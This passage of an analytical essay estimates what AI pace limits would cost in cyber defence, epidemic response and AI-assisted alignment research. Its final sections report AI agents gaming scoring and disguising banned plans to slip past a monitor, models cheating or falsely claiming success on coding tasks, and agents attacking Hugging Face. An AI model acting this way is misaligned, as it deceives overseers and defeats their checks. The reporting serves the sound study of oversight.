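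Many of the findings may also not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as low severity. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out the low number of fixes and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, 2026). The queue could be mostly dangerous flaws waiting for a volunteer or mostly reports that need no fix, but faster AI searching would not have shortened it in either case.

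Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they did not need volunteers to accept the changes. Anthropic sells the model, and its figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Still, the figure suggests that a shortage of people to check open-source fixes delays them more than the time it takes to write them.

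So a limit on how fast AI may search for flaws would do little to slow cyber defence at the moment. A limit on the tools that help people check findings could slow it more. Anthropic has launched a scanner that lets maintainers sort the findings themselves, and Stenberg used it on his 34 reports. A law that required him to approve each of the scanner's steps would lengthen the queue of findings waiting to be checked.

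### Installing fixes

A fix doesn't protect a system until it is installed, and publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong. Google has found a system that makes this comparison for popular web applications, writes an attack and launches it with no person involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Its operator had connected it to several leading models and to others running locally. If the developers of the leading models had obeyed a limit, he could have continued with the local ones, perhaps less effectively.

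Defenders have little time to install a fix for a new flaw. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that serious flaws took a median of 5.0 days in 2025 to get from publication to the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 8.5 days the year before. In the third quarter of 2026, attacks began three days after disclosure on average, and 71% began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026). AI was an operational part of only 8% of the reports, so attackers mostly reached this speed without it.

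Some attackers exploit flaws before they are publicly disclosed. VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that were first seen being exploited in 2025, and attackers used 29% of them on or before the day of disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a fix was available. Installing fixes faster doesn't help against these attacks until a fix exists.

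*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) gives a much longer estimate. Across 1,656 flaws on the US government's list, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and almost half took more than a year. The list began in 2021 and took in many older flaws, which raises the estimate. But a study of only recent flaws errs the other way, because it leaves out those that attackers will first use later. Both estimates are useful, since an organisation needs to install some fixes within days, while many victims fall to flaws they could have fixed long before.

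Defenders take far longer than five days. Moody's found that flaws attackers are known to use take a median of 87 days to fix, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). An official at the US health research agency ARPA-H told reporters in 2025 that the average is 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Defenders can patch faster when they have to. The US government gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw in November. *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the average among customers of the security company Synack fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

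Much of the delay in installing updates comes from testing, from waiting for a night when a system can go offline, and from old machines that people are reluctant to change. An approval rule for AI agents would barely lengthen this delay, but it could keep organisations from shortening it. For example, an organisation might want an agent to test every update on a copy of its systems and install those that pass.

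AI can also help choose which updates to install first. Around 95,000 flaws received an official number in 2026 by mid-November, and only about 200 made the list of flaws known to be under attack, according to Hackaday. Administrators could leave the other 99.8% for later if they knew which flaws would make the list, but nobody knows that on the day a flaw is published.

### Detecting an intruder

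Victims take a long time to notice an intruder. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases it was 122 days. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, as often happens when attackers demand a ransom.

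AI can help by reading records of network activity around the clock and picking out the few that matter. Someone still has to see the alert and believe it, which can take all weekend if nobody is on duty.

An approval rule that covered only actions that change something might not slow detection, because reading a log changes nothing. An hourly cap would be worse, because an attacker who knew about it could trigger false alarms until the agent had used it up.

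### Containing him

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software. At two minutes per step, the hospital engineer in the earlier example could approve 14 of her 120 containment steps in 29 minutes. If she approved the whole plan at once, she would have time to spare against the average group but not against the fastest.

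Mandiant measured a different interval, the time a criminal who breaks in takes to hand over access to a second group, which may then install ransomware. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the groups now plan ahead. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so they have nothing left to negotiate. Mandiant advises defenders to act on minor alerts before the second group starts work, but they can have very little time to do so.

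These figures come from companies that sell fast responses, and they describe criminals who want money quickly. A spy who has been in a network for four months will probably do little additional damage in the hour an approval takes.

A limit on AI would do little to slow cybercriminals. Mandiant doesn't think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025, and most of them still came from ordinary mistakes by people and organisations. Attackers who move quickly through preparation and simple scripts would be just as fast under any limit on AI, while a defender whose agent had to wait for approval would fall behind. A limit may slow more attackers as more of them rent AI agents.

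Older security software disconnects infected machines automatically, following rules the customer sets in advance. A law that covered only AI might not affect it. An AI agent can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which is when a hospital would lose most by waiting.

### Investigating what he did

The best-documented case of AI in this last step is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, days after the attack. An autonomous system of AI agents entered through the part of the company's network that processes datasets, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack.

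Investigators then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct their order, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. AI agents did this in hours, and the company estimates that it would usually take days. At ten seconds per event, a person would need about 47 hours to read them all, before working out how they fitted together.

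The investigators first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack material, and the services' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. It advises other defenders to have such a model checked and ready before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

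The defenders were therefore bound by rules that did not bind their attacker, and the same could happen under a pace limit. But a refusal stopped them, and waiting would not have overcome it, whereas a speed cap would have let the work continue slowly. Hugging Face got around the refusal because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. A small clinic probably could not have done so.

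The case supports a limit more than it first appears to, because the attacking agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI would obey a law that required approval for each action. At one minute per approval, 17,000 actions would have taken one person almost 12 days of nonstop work, and the approver might have noticed that the agents were attacking another company. The same law would also have slowed Hugging Face's investigators. Few intruders would obey it, so it would usually slow only the investigation.

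### When fast defence does the damage

In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection rules for its security software to Windows computers around the world all at once, in order to catch new attacks sooner. An error in the update crashed 8.5 million of the computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand, which took days.

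If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it crashed and waited 90 minutes, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The other customers would have gone 90 minutes longer without protection against the new attacks it covered, but few would have faced one in that time. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates in stages. Even a full day of staging is short compared with the 87-day wait for a typical fix.

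Requiring a person to approve CrowdStrike's faulty update would probably not have helped. The update had passed the company's automated checks, and a two-minute review would have been unlikely to find an error they had missed. A delay between updating the first machines and updating the rest would have helped.

Smaller failures of this kind are common. In April 2026 a Windows security update failed to install on some servers and could make others restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft had to release an emergency update to fix it. Failures like this are one reason some administrators test updates before installing them.

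AI will make the choice between speed and testing more common. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished checking them. A customer under attack may reasonably take that risk, but one that runs a hospital's intensive care machines probably shouldn't when it isn't under attack.

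Containment can also go wrong, as in the earlier case of the backup mistaken for an attack. But that mistake affects one organisation, which can usually reconnect its servers. A faulty update can reach millions of machines that their owners then have to repair one by one. So a short delay is worth more before a worldwide update than before a containment step.

### The steps a limit would hurt most and least

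Suppose a limit adds one hour to each step. The effect depends on how long the step takes already.

| Step | How long it takes now | Effect of one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | About 28,000 findings are already waiting | None while the queue lasts |
| Writing a fix | Two weeks for a serious flaw in open-source software | 0.3% longer |
| Installing it | 87 days for flaws under attack | 0.05% longer |
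| Detecting an intruder | 14 days | 0.3% longer, but an early catch may become a late one |
| Containing him | 29 minutes before an average criminal spreads | He reaches other machines |
| Investigating | Hours with AI, days without | Stolen passwords stay valid for longer |

Delay does the most harm in containment, because an hour is about twice as long as an average criminal needs to spread through a network. In the worked example, slower containment was also the reason the uniform limit did more harm than good. Investigation is the next most affected, because agents make thousands of small queries, and if each one needed approval, the delay would be days instead of an hour. Slow investigation also delays containment, because defenders can't cancel a stolen password until they know that the intruder has it.

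An hourly cap would badly impair detection, though a rule that did not restrict reading would hardly affect it. Limits would affect the installation of fixes least, because people already take months to install them. They would also do little to slow the search for flaws until reviewers can keep up with the models.

A training pause would change which defensive work is affected most. It would mainly slow the search for security flaws, because each new model has found some that earlier ones missed. Containment and investigation would lose nothing at first.

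An approval rule will slow cyber defence more as people hand over more of the work to AI agents. Approval now takes up little of a hospital's three-month wait for an update, but it could become the longest part of the process if the hospital lets agents install updates within a day.

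## What a limit costs in the response to an epidemic

An intruder in a computer network can do their damage within an hour, but an epidemic spreads for months, and the response also takes months. People detect the outbreak, find out what the pathogen is and how it spreads, design a vaccine or drug, test it in the laboratory and run trials in volunteers. If a regulator approves the product, factories make it and health workers deliver it. AI can speed up the parts of this work done on a computer. The rest depends on immune systems, factories and officials, which a limit on AI wouldn't slow.

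### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

Vaccination against COVID-19 began 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome, according to the dates used in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024). The table breaks down those days using the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
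| 11 January | Scientists publish the genome | |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 63 |
| 27 July | Final-stage trials begin | 133 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 105 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises it | 23 |
| 8 December | Britain starts vaccinating | 6 |

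Design took two days, before today's AI tools existed. If a limit had tripled that time, people would have waited four days longer, about 1% of the total time. Trials in people took 238 days, or 72% of the total.

The two-day design time is a little misleading, because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which protein to copy. With an unfamiliar virus, design could take much longer and AI could save much more time.

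In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat, less than a third of the time it took for COVID-19. The G7 and the G20 support the goal, called the 100 Days Mission. Its first big test came in May 2026, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no vaccine.

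### Detecting the outbreak

WHO declared the Bundibugyo emergency 12 days after it received the first case reports, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16 (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, attribute the faster response to preparation before the outbreak and don't mention AI.

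Finding individual patients went much worse. In an interview with Chironda (2026), *Epidemic Coalition Focuses on Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine*, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, described large gaps in contact tracing. More than 100 armed groups operate in the region, and fighting has displaced nearly a million people in the worst-hit province. Some residents distrust outsiders or think the virus is a hoax. In December, health workers were still finding new cases among people nobody had been monitoring, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026).

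Software can help interpret the data that do arrive. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) announced $3.9m for three projects that combine case reports, laboratory results, virus genomes and population movements into regular forecasts. A pace limit that covered such software could delay forecasts, but people would still have to visit villages to ask who has been ill.

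AI could matter more for noticing a new disease. oliviahelens, a newsletter writer who works on biosecurity at the Institute for Progress, helped write a proposal for the US government to spend $80m a year on an early-warning system. The system would sequence the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics, and AI tools would search billions of data points for threats. A limit that slowed the search by a week would delay the whole response by a week, because researchers can't start on a vaccine until someone notices the disease.

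### Characterising the virus, designing a vaccine and testing it

AI has probably shortened characterisation more than any other step. Laboratories used to take months or years to work out a protein's shape, and programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many shapes from a genetic sequence in minutes. Researchers still have to confirm the predictions that matter, and they have to study patients to learn how a virus spreads between people.

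AI can also design a vaccine's antigen, the part the immune system learns to attack. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-off DIOSynVax ran what they describe as the first human trial of an antigen designed entirely by AI, meant to protect against a whole group of coronaviruses. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, 39 volunteers received two doses 28 days apart. The trial raised no safety concerns, but the vaccine only slightly increased antibodies against the Delta and Omicron variants and had little effect against the original strain. All the volunteers had already received COVID-19 vaccines, which makes the result hard to interpret.

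A second study will have about 200 participants, according to MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*. Andy Pollard of the Oxford Vaccine Group, who was not involved, was impressed by the animal data but said human trials are the real test.

The Cambridge team wants vaccines ready before an outbreak, so a limit that slowed their design work would lead to deaths only if a pandemic began during the delay. If we assume a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, the chance of one beginning during a three-month delay is about 0.5%.

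Oxford saved design time on its Bundibugyo vaccine in another way, by adapting the technology behind the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI had funded three Bundibugyo vaccines within two weeks of the outbreak.

Laboratory tests are much harder to speed up. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically do a significant constraint. An AI system might propose 1,000 antigens overnight, but someone has to make them, and a vaccinated mouse needs weeks to develop antibodies. If the laboratory can test only 50 of the 1,000, a model working at a twentieth of the speed would still propose enough. However, better models might pick a better 50, and a training pause would delay those models.

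### Trials and approval

Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental Bundibugyo vaccine 80 days after the first case report. Reaching that stage took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though work on a vaccine had already begun. Oxford's first trial checked for safety and an immune response in 50 healthy adults. AI could help plan such a trial or analyse its results, but it can't bring forward a second dose due on day 28.

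Showing that a vaccine prevents disease takes longer. The Tumaini trial in Congo began on 23 October 2026 with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against a related Ebola virus. Its teams find contacts of confirmed patients and offer them the vaccine. Participants can join up to 21 days after exposure, and researchers then have to wait to see who falls ill. WHO expects the first results to take several months, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. AI could probably help this trial most by forecasting where the virus will spread, which could let the teams reach contacts sooner.

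Regulators and ethics committees also add time. Tumaini was still waiting for approval ten days before it began, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). WHO's advisers reviewed the Oxford vaccine in late October, and the first participant received it on 30 November. An AI system could check an application for missing data within minutes, and if a limit made that take a day, the applicants would hardly notice.

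Oxford's vaccine entered its efficacy trial about 200 days after the emergency declaration. The COVID-19 vaccines reached the same stage 198 days after the genome was published. The comparison is loose, because the two counts start from different events, and Congo has an armed conflict and far less money. But six years of improvement in AI did not make this part of the response visibly faster.

### Manufacture and delivery

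The Serum Institute of India said it had produced about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine within two weeks, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). It had those doses by 13 July, but the first participant in Congo did not receive one until 30 November, 140 days later. In that time the number of confirmed cases rose from about 1,800 to more than 12,100, and by the end of November about 6,000 people had died. The figures for 30 November come from allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

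Officials had good reason not to hand out the doses in July, when nobody knew whether the vaccine was safe or effective. Neither design nor manufacture was holding up the response, so faster AI at those steps would have added to the stock of untested vaccine.

If the vaccine works, delivery could become the next delay. The affected area has nearly 20 million people, so 620,000 doses would cover about 3%. Vaccinating only patients' contacts would take far fewer doses, but it requires reliable contact tracing, which the region lacks. Doctors Without Borders has asked for enough doses at prices close to the cost of production. Lurie and Kelland conclude that a response depends on every step from detection to delivery, so faster design alone isn't enough. They also say CEPI needs another $128m, so they have a reason to stress the gaps, but the 140 days support their conclusion.

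### A limit costs more as the other steps get faster

Suppose the steps whose speed depends on AI, such as analysing genomes, designing candidates and processing trial data, take 25 days. If a limit requires people to approve each stage, the same work takes 75 days. Both numbers are assumptions.

| Assumed response | AI-paced steps | Other steps | Total without a limit | Total with a limit | Increase |
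|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trials and delivery | 25 days | 275 days | 300 days | 350 days | 17% |
| The 100-day goal | 25 days | 75 days | 100 days | 150 days | 50% |

The limit adds 50 days in both cases but does more harm to the faster response. A government might accept a 17% increase in exchange for safer AI. If it then spent ten years building factories and trial networks to reach the 100-day goal, the same law would cancel a quarter of the 200 days saved.

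The example also assumes that each step waits for the one before. In practice the steps overlap, as when the Serum Institute made doses before the first trial had started. If 30 of the 50 extra days fall while a trial is running anyway, the response takes only 20 days longer. A 300-day response can absorb more of the delay this way than a 100-day one, where people have already removed most of the waiting. So the limit would probably delay the faster response by more days, as well as by a larger share of its total time.

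### What a day of delay costs

Barnsley and colleagues estimated how many deaths a faster vaccine would have prevented. They fitted a model of how COVID-19 spreads to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. Then they simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published, instead of 8 December. They moved each country's rollout 232 days earlier but otherwise left it unchanged, and they kept lockdowns and other restrictions as they were.

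In this version, 8.33 million fewer people die by the end of 2021 (95% range 7.70 to 8.68 million). That is 57% of the excess deaths in the 180 countries and territories covered, which exclude China. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the deaths averted and high-income countries for 1.33 million, because rich countries had already vaccinated many people before lifting their restrictions.

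Governments with an early vaccine would probably have lifted restrictions sooner. If they had done so quickly after reaching their vaccination targets, the faster vaccine would have averted 5.76 million deaths and spared the average country 70 days of restrictions. Another scenario kept restrictions as they were but added unlimited manufacturing and better health systems. Averted deaths rose to 11.01 million, 2.7 million more than with the faster vaccine alone under the same restrictions. AI may have little to do with those improvements in manufacturing and health systems.

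Dividing 8.33 million deaths by 232 days gives about 36,000 deaths for each day of delay. At that rate, the 50-day delay in the example would lead to 1.8 million deaths. This is an average, and COVID-19 deaths came in waves, so a 50-day delay before the Delta wave of 2021 would have led to more deaths than one in a quiet period. The toll depends even more on the disease. Bundibugyo killed about 30 people a day between the emergency declaration and the end of November, so a vaccine arriving 50 days sooner would have saved about 1,500 people even if it had prevented every death.

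Barnsley and colleagues don't estimate how much of the time AI could save. They assume a vaccine on day 100, whether that comes from faster design, faster trials or better preparation. Meeting that date would have required drastically shortening the 238 days of trials, which faster computing alone would not do. They also assume that a 100-day vaccine works as well as the real ones did, and they warn that earlier vaccination could have changed people's behaviour and the evolution of new variants. CEPI, whose goal the study evaluates, paid for it, though the researchers say they were free to design it themselves.

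Any comparison with the risk that a limit removes has to account for how rare pandemics are. If the yearly chance of one like COVID-19 is 2%, again an assumption, a limit that adds 50 days would cause about 36,000 expected deaths a year, and one that adds five days would cause about 3,600.

### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Some defences work before an epidemic starts. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for genes that code for dangerous proteins, so that a customer can't simply buy the gene for a toxin. The software compares each order with known threats, so it could miss a dangerous protein if AI can redesign it to have an unfamiliar sequence.

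Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested for that gap in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through. The researchers then worked with the screening providers to update the software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test, according to GlobalSpec.

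The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first counts misses among all the variants and the second covers only the most dangerous ones. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, the news report in the journal Science, says that Wittmann made the designs the year before publication. Finding the gap, repairing it and publishing the results therefore took at most about two years.

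AI produced the 75,000 variants, but much of the repair required people from several organisations to agree on changes and make them. A cap on how fast AI may generate designs would have delayed the test more than the repair, and an attacker with the same open-source tools could have ignored it. A rule barring researchers from using such tools would have done the most damage, because the gap would have stayed open until somebody else found it.

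### Amodei's argument that biology favours the attacker

Dario Amodei thinks AI may help attackers more than defenders in biology. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, published by Anthropic, he worried that capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme. He was replying to a letter in which technology companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted developers to settle the question by testing models before release.

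The first COVID-19 doses arrived in 11 months, so "multi-year" overstates how long they took. The term better describes the whole vaccination campaign, since more than 90 countries missed WHO's target of 40% coverage by the end of 2021.

The proposal that oliviahelens helped write similarly holds that attackers mainly lack information and practical skill, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment. AI supplies information, so it helps attackers more.

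If that is right, the argument supports slowing dangerous capabilities more than it supports speeding up the response. Faster AI would shorten only the 25 days of a 300-day response whose pace depends on AI, but delaying a dangerous capability by a year would give governments time to stockpile respirators, prepare factories and install air-cleaning equipment. A pace limit on AI would hardly slow that work. The delay is worth little if governments don't fund the work, though, and Amodei's argument doesn't show that they will.

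Attackers also need laboratories, equipment and trained people. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers these physical barriers real but weakening. The proposal acknowledges a heated debate over whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and says the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, but higher scores don't show that a user can grow a virus.

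Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. As with cybercriminals, a limit on dangerous capabilities therefore has to take effect before release in every country that builds such models. Amodei thinks China might cooperate, since preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too. Most states have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons themselves.

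A natural epidemic has no attacker for a limit on AI to slow down, so the limit can only delay the response to a virus like Bundibugyo. The delay is small if trials and delivery take up most of the response time.

Under the earlier assumptions, a limit that delays the response to an epidemic by 50 days causes 36,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill 20 million people, about as many as COVID-19 did. The limit then prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.18 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.32%. If the delay is only five days, a reduction of 0.018 points is enough. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, but the tenfold difference shows why it matters whether a limit slows all biological work or only the dangerous part.

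Defensive research is hard to separate from dangerous research, because knowing how a virus infects people helps in making both vaccines and weapons. When Anthropic released its model Fable, it blocked the model from answering any biology-related question, according to oliviahelens. It later reduced these refusals by about 85% with better filters, so it could apparently allow most of the questions it had blocked at first.

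## What a limit costs in AI-assisted alignment research

Alignment research happens mostly on computers. Someone has an idea, writes code, trains or tests a model and reads the results, and AI can now do a good part of this. A vaccine trial still has to wait for people's immune systems to respond, so a limit on AI could slow alignment research more than it slows the response to an epidemic. But the limit would also delay the dangerous models that the research has to be ready for, giving researchers longer to finish.

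### How much work gets done in time

Alignment work does the most good if people finish it before the dangerous capability arrives. The amount finished by then is:

S = (h + a) × T

Here *h* is the amount of work done per year at human pace, such as deciding what to test and judging what a result means. *a* is the amount done per year at AI speed, such as writing code and running experiments, and *T* is the number of years until the capability arrives.

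A uniform limit that slows AI *k*-fold cuts the AI-paced work to *a*/*k* a year and stretches the time to *kT*:

S = (h + a/k) × kT = (kh + a) × T

The agents do the same amount of work as before, but more slowly, which gives people time to do *k* times as much. The combined total therefore rises whenever *h* is above zero. In the earlier example, where a uniform limit pushed the safeguards from 18 months to 36, *h* was zero.

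Now assume that people do 1 unit of alignment work a year, AI does 3, the capability is 2 years away, and the limit slows AI fourfold. In the last two rows of the table, a rival developer outside the limit reaches the capability after 3 years.

| Assumed case | Units per year | Years | Alignment work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Uniform limit | 1.75 | 8 | 14 |
| Limit, alignment work exempt | 4 | 8 | 32 |
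| Uniform limit, rival arrives first | 1.75 | 3 | 5.25 |
| Alignment work exempt, rival arrives first | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Without a rival, even the uniform limit is better than none. With a rival, it leaves less alignment work done than no limit would, unless the rival needs at least 4.6 years to reach the capability. A gentler limit that slows AI 1.5-fold does better. The leader then reaches the capability after 3 years, at the same time as the rival, with 9 units of alignment work done.

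The gain from a uniform limit also shrinks as AI takes over more of the research. If people did 0.2 units a year and AI did 3.8, the fourfold limit would raise the total from 8 to only 9.2.

The formula assumes that AI sets the pace of capability research, so that slowing AI fourfold delays the capability fourfold. But if capability research has the same mix as alignment research, one part human to three parts AI, it slows only about 2.3-fold. The capability then arrives after 4.6 years, and total alignment work is 8, the same as without a limit. An approval rule for agents therefore adds alignment work only if alignment research depends more on people than capability research does. A cap on capability progress itself avoids this problem.

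A weaker assumption is that *a* doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Better models are probably better at alignment research, and a limit on development delays them.

### What AI now does in alignment research

AI agents can already do some alignment research with little help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open-weight models. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wants.

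For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result where the other four could build on it.

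The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closes. If a model scores 0.4 on an honesty test before training and 0.7 afterwards, the training has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five such tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that clearly lowered the model's general abilities didn't count.

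Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour in computing, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents, whose best method was only 20% ahead of it, according to Anthropic.

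In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, scores 72%.

How much a limit would have slowed these experiments depends on what people had to approve. Someone who spent ten minutes reviewing each of 150 methods would need 25 hours, or about three working days, while the search itself now takes two days at most. Approving every command would take far longer.

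The results cover only failures that already have a test, which new or rare failures lack. Chen and colleagues also warn that the improvements might not survive further training and that the methods might damage abilities the team didn't measure. They first called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures.

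Two experiments from earlier in 2026 gave similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) with minimal human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an experiment on the more open-ended problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers there too, according to a summary on Anthropic's research blog. All of this work comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, or from its fellowship programme.

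### Whether people can check the work

An AI monitor checked all 1,601 attempts in the ten-failure study for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method to see if random variation would produce a higher score. In eight, it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 became a winning method. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues think a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or pick out its lucky runs.

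Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that honest mistakes by AI agents may be harder to catch than cheating. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly. One is deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

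Errors can also arise when people combine sound results. Suppose a model passes five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they share one blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same agent designed them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. In most sciences later experiments expose such a mistake, but in alignment people may discover it only after they have deployed the dangerous model.

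Human researchers make these errors too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much more often AI makes them. But they cite company tests in which current models were dishonest about hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

Anthropic has had trouble checking its own models. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. In September it found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it called the field "unsettled science".

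People have also fallen behind on more routine checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than its staff could check them. These environments are the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes for about a month so that the checkers could catch up, and they flagged more than 10% of the environments.

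If checking is the bottleneck, the alignment calculation changes. Suppose people can check only 1.5 of the 3 units of work AI produces each year, and unchecked work counts for nothing. Two years without a limit then yield 5 units instead of 8. Slowing AI to half speed loses no useful work per year, because people can check everything the agents produce, and the total doubles to 10. An exemption also adds less. Under the fourfold limit, it raises the total from 14 to 20 instead of 32.

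### Whether alignment research needs better models

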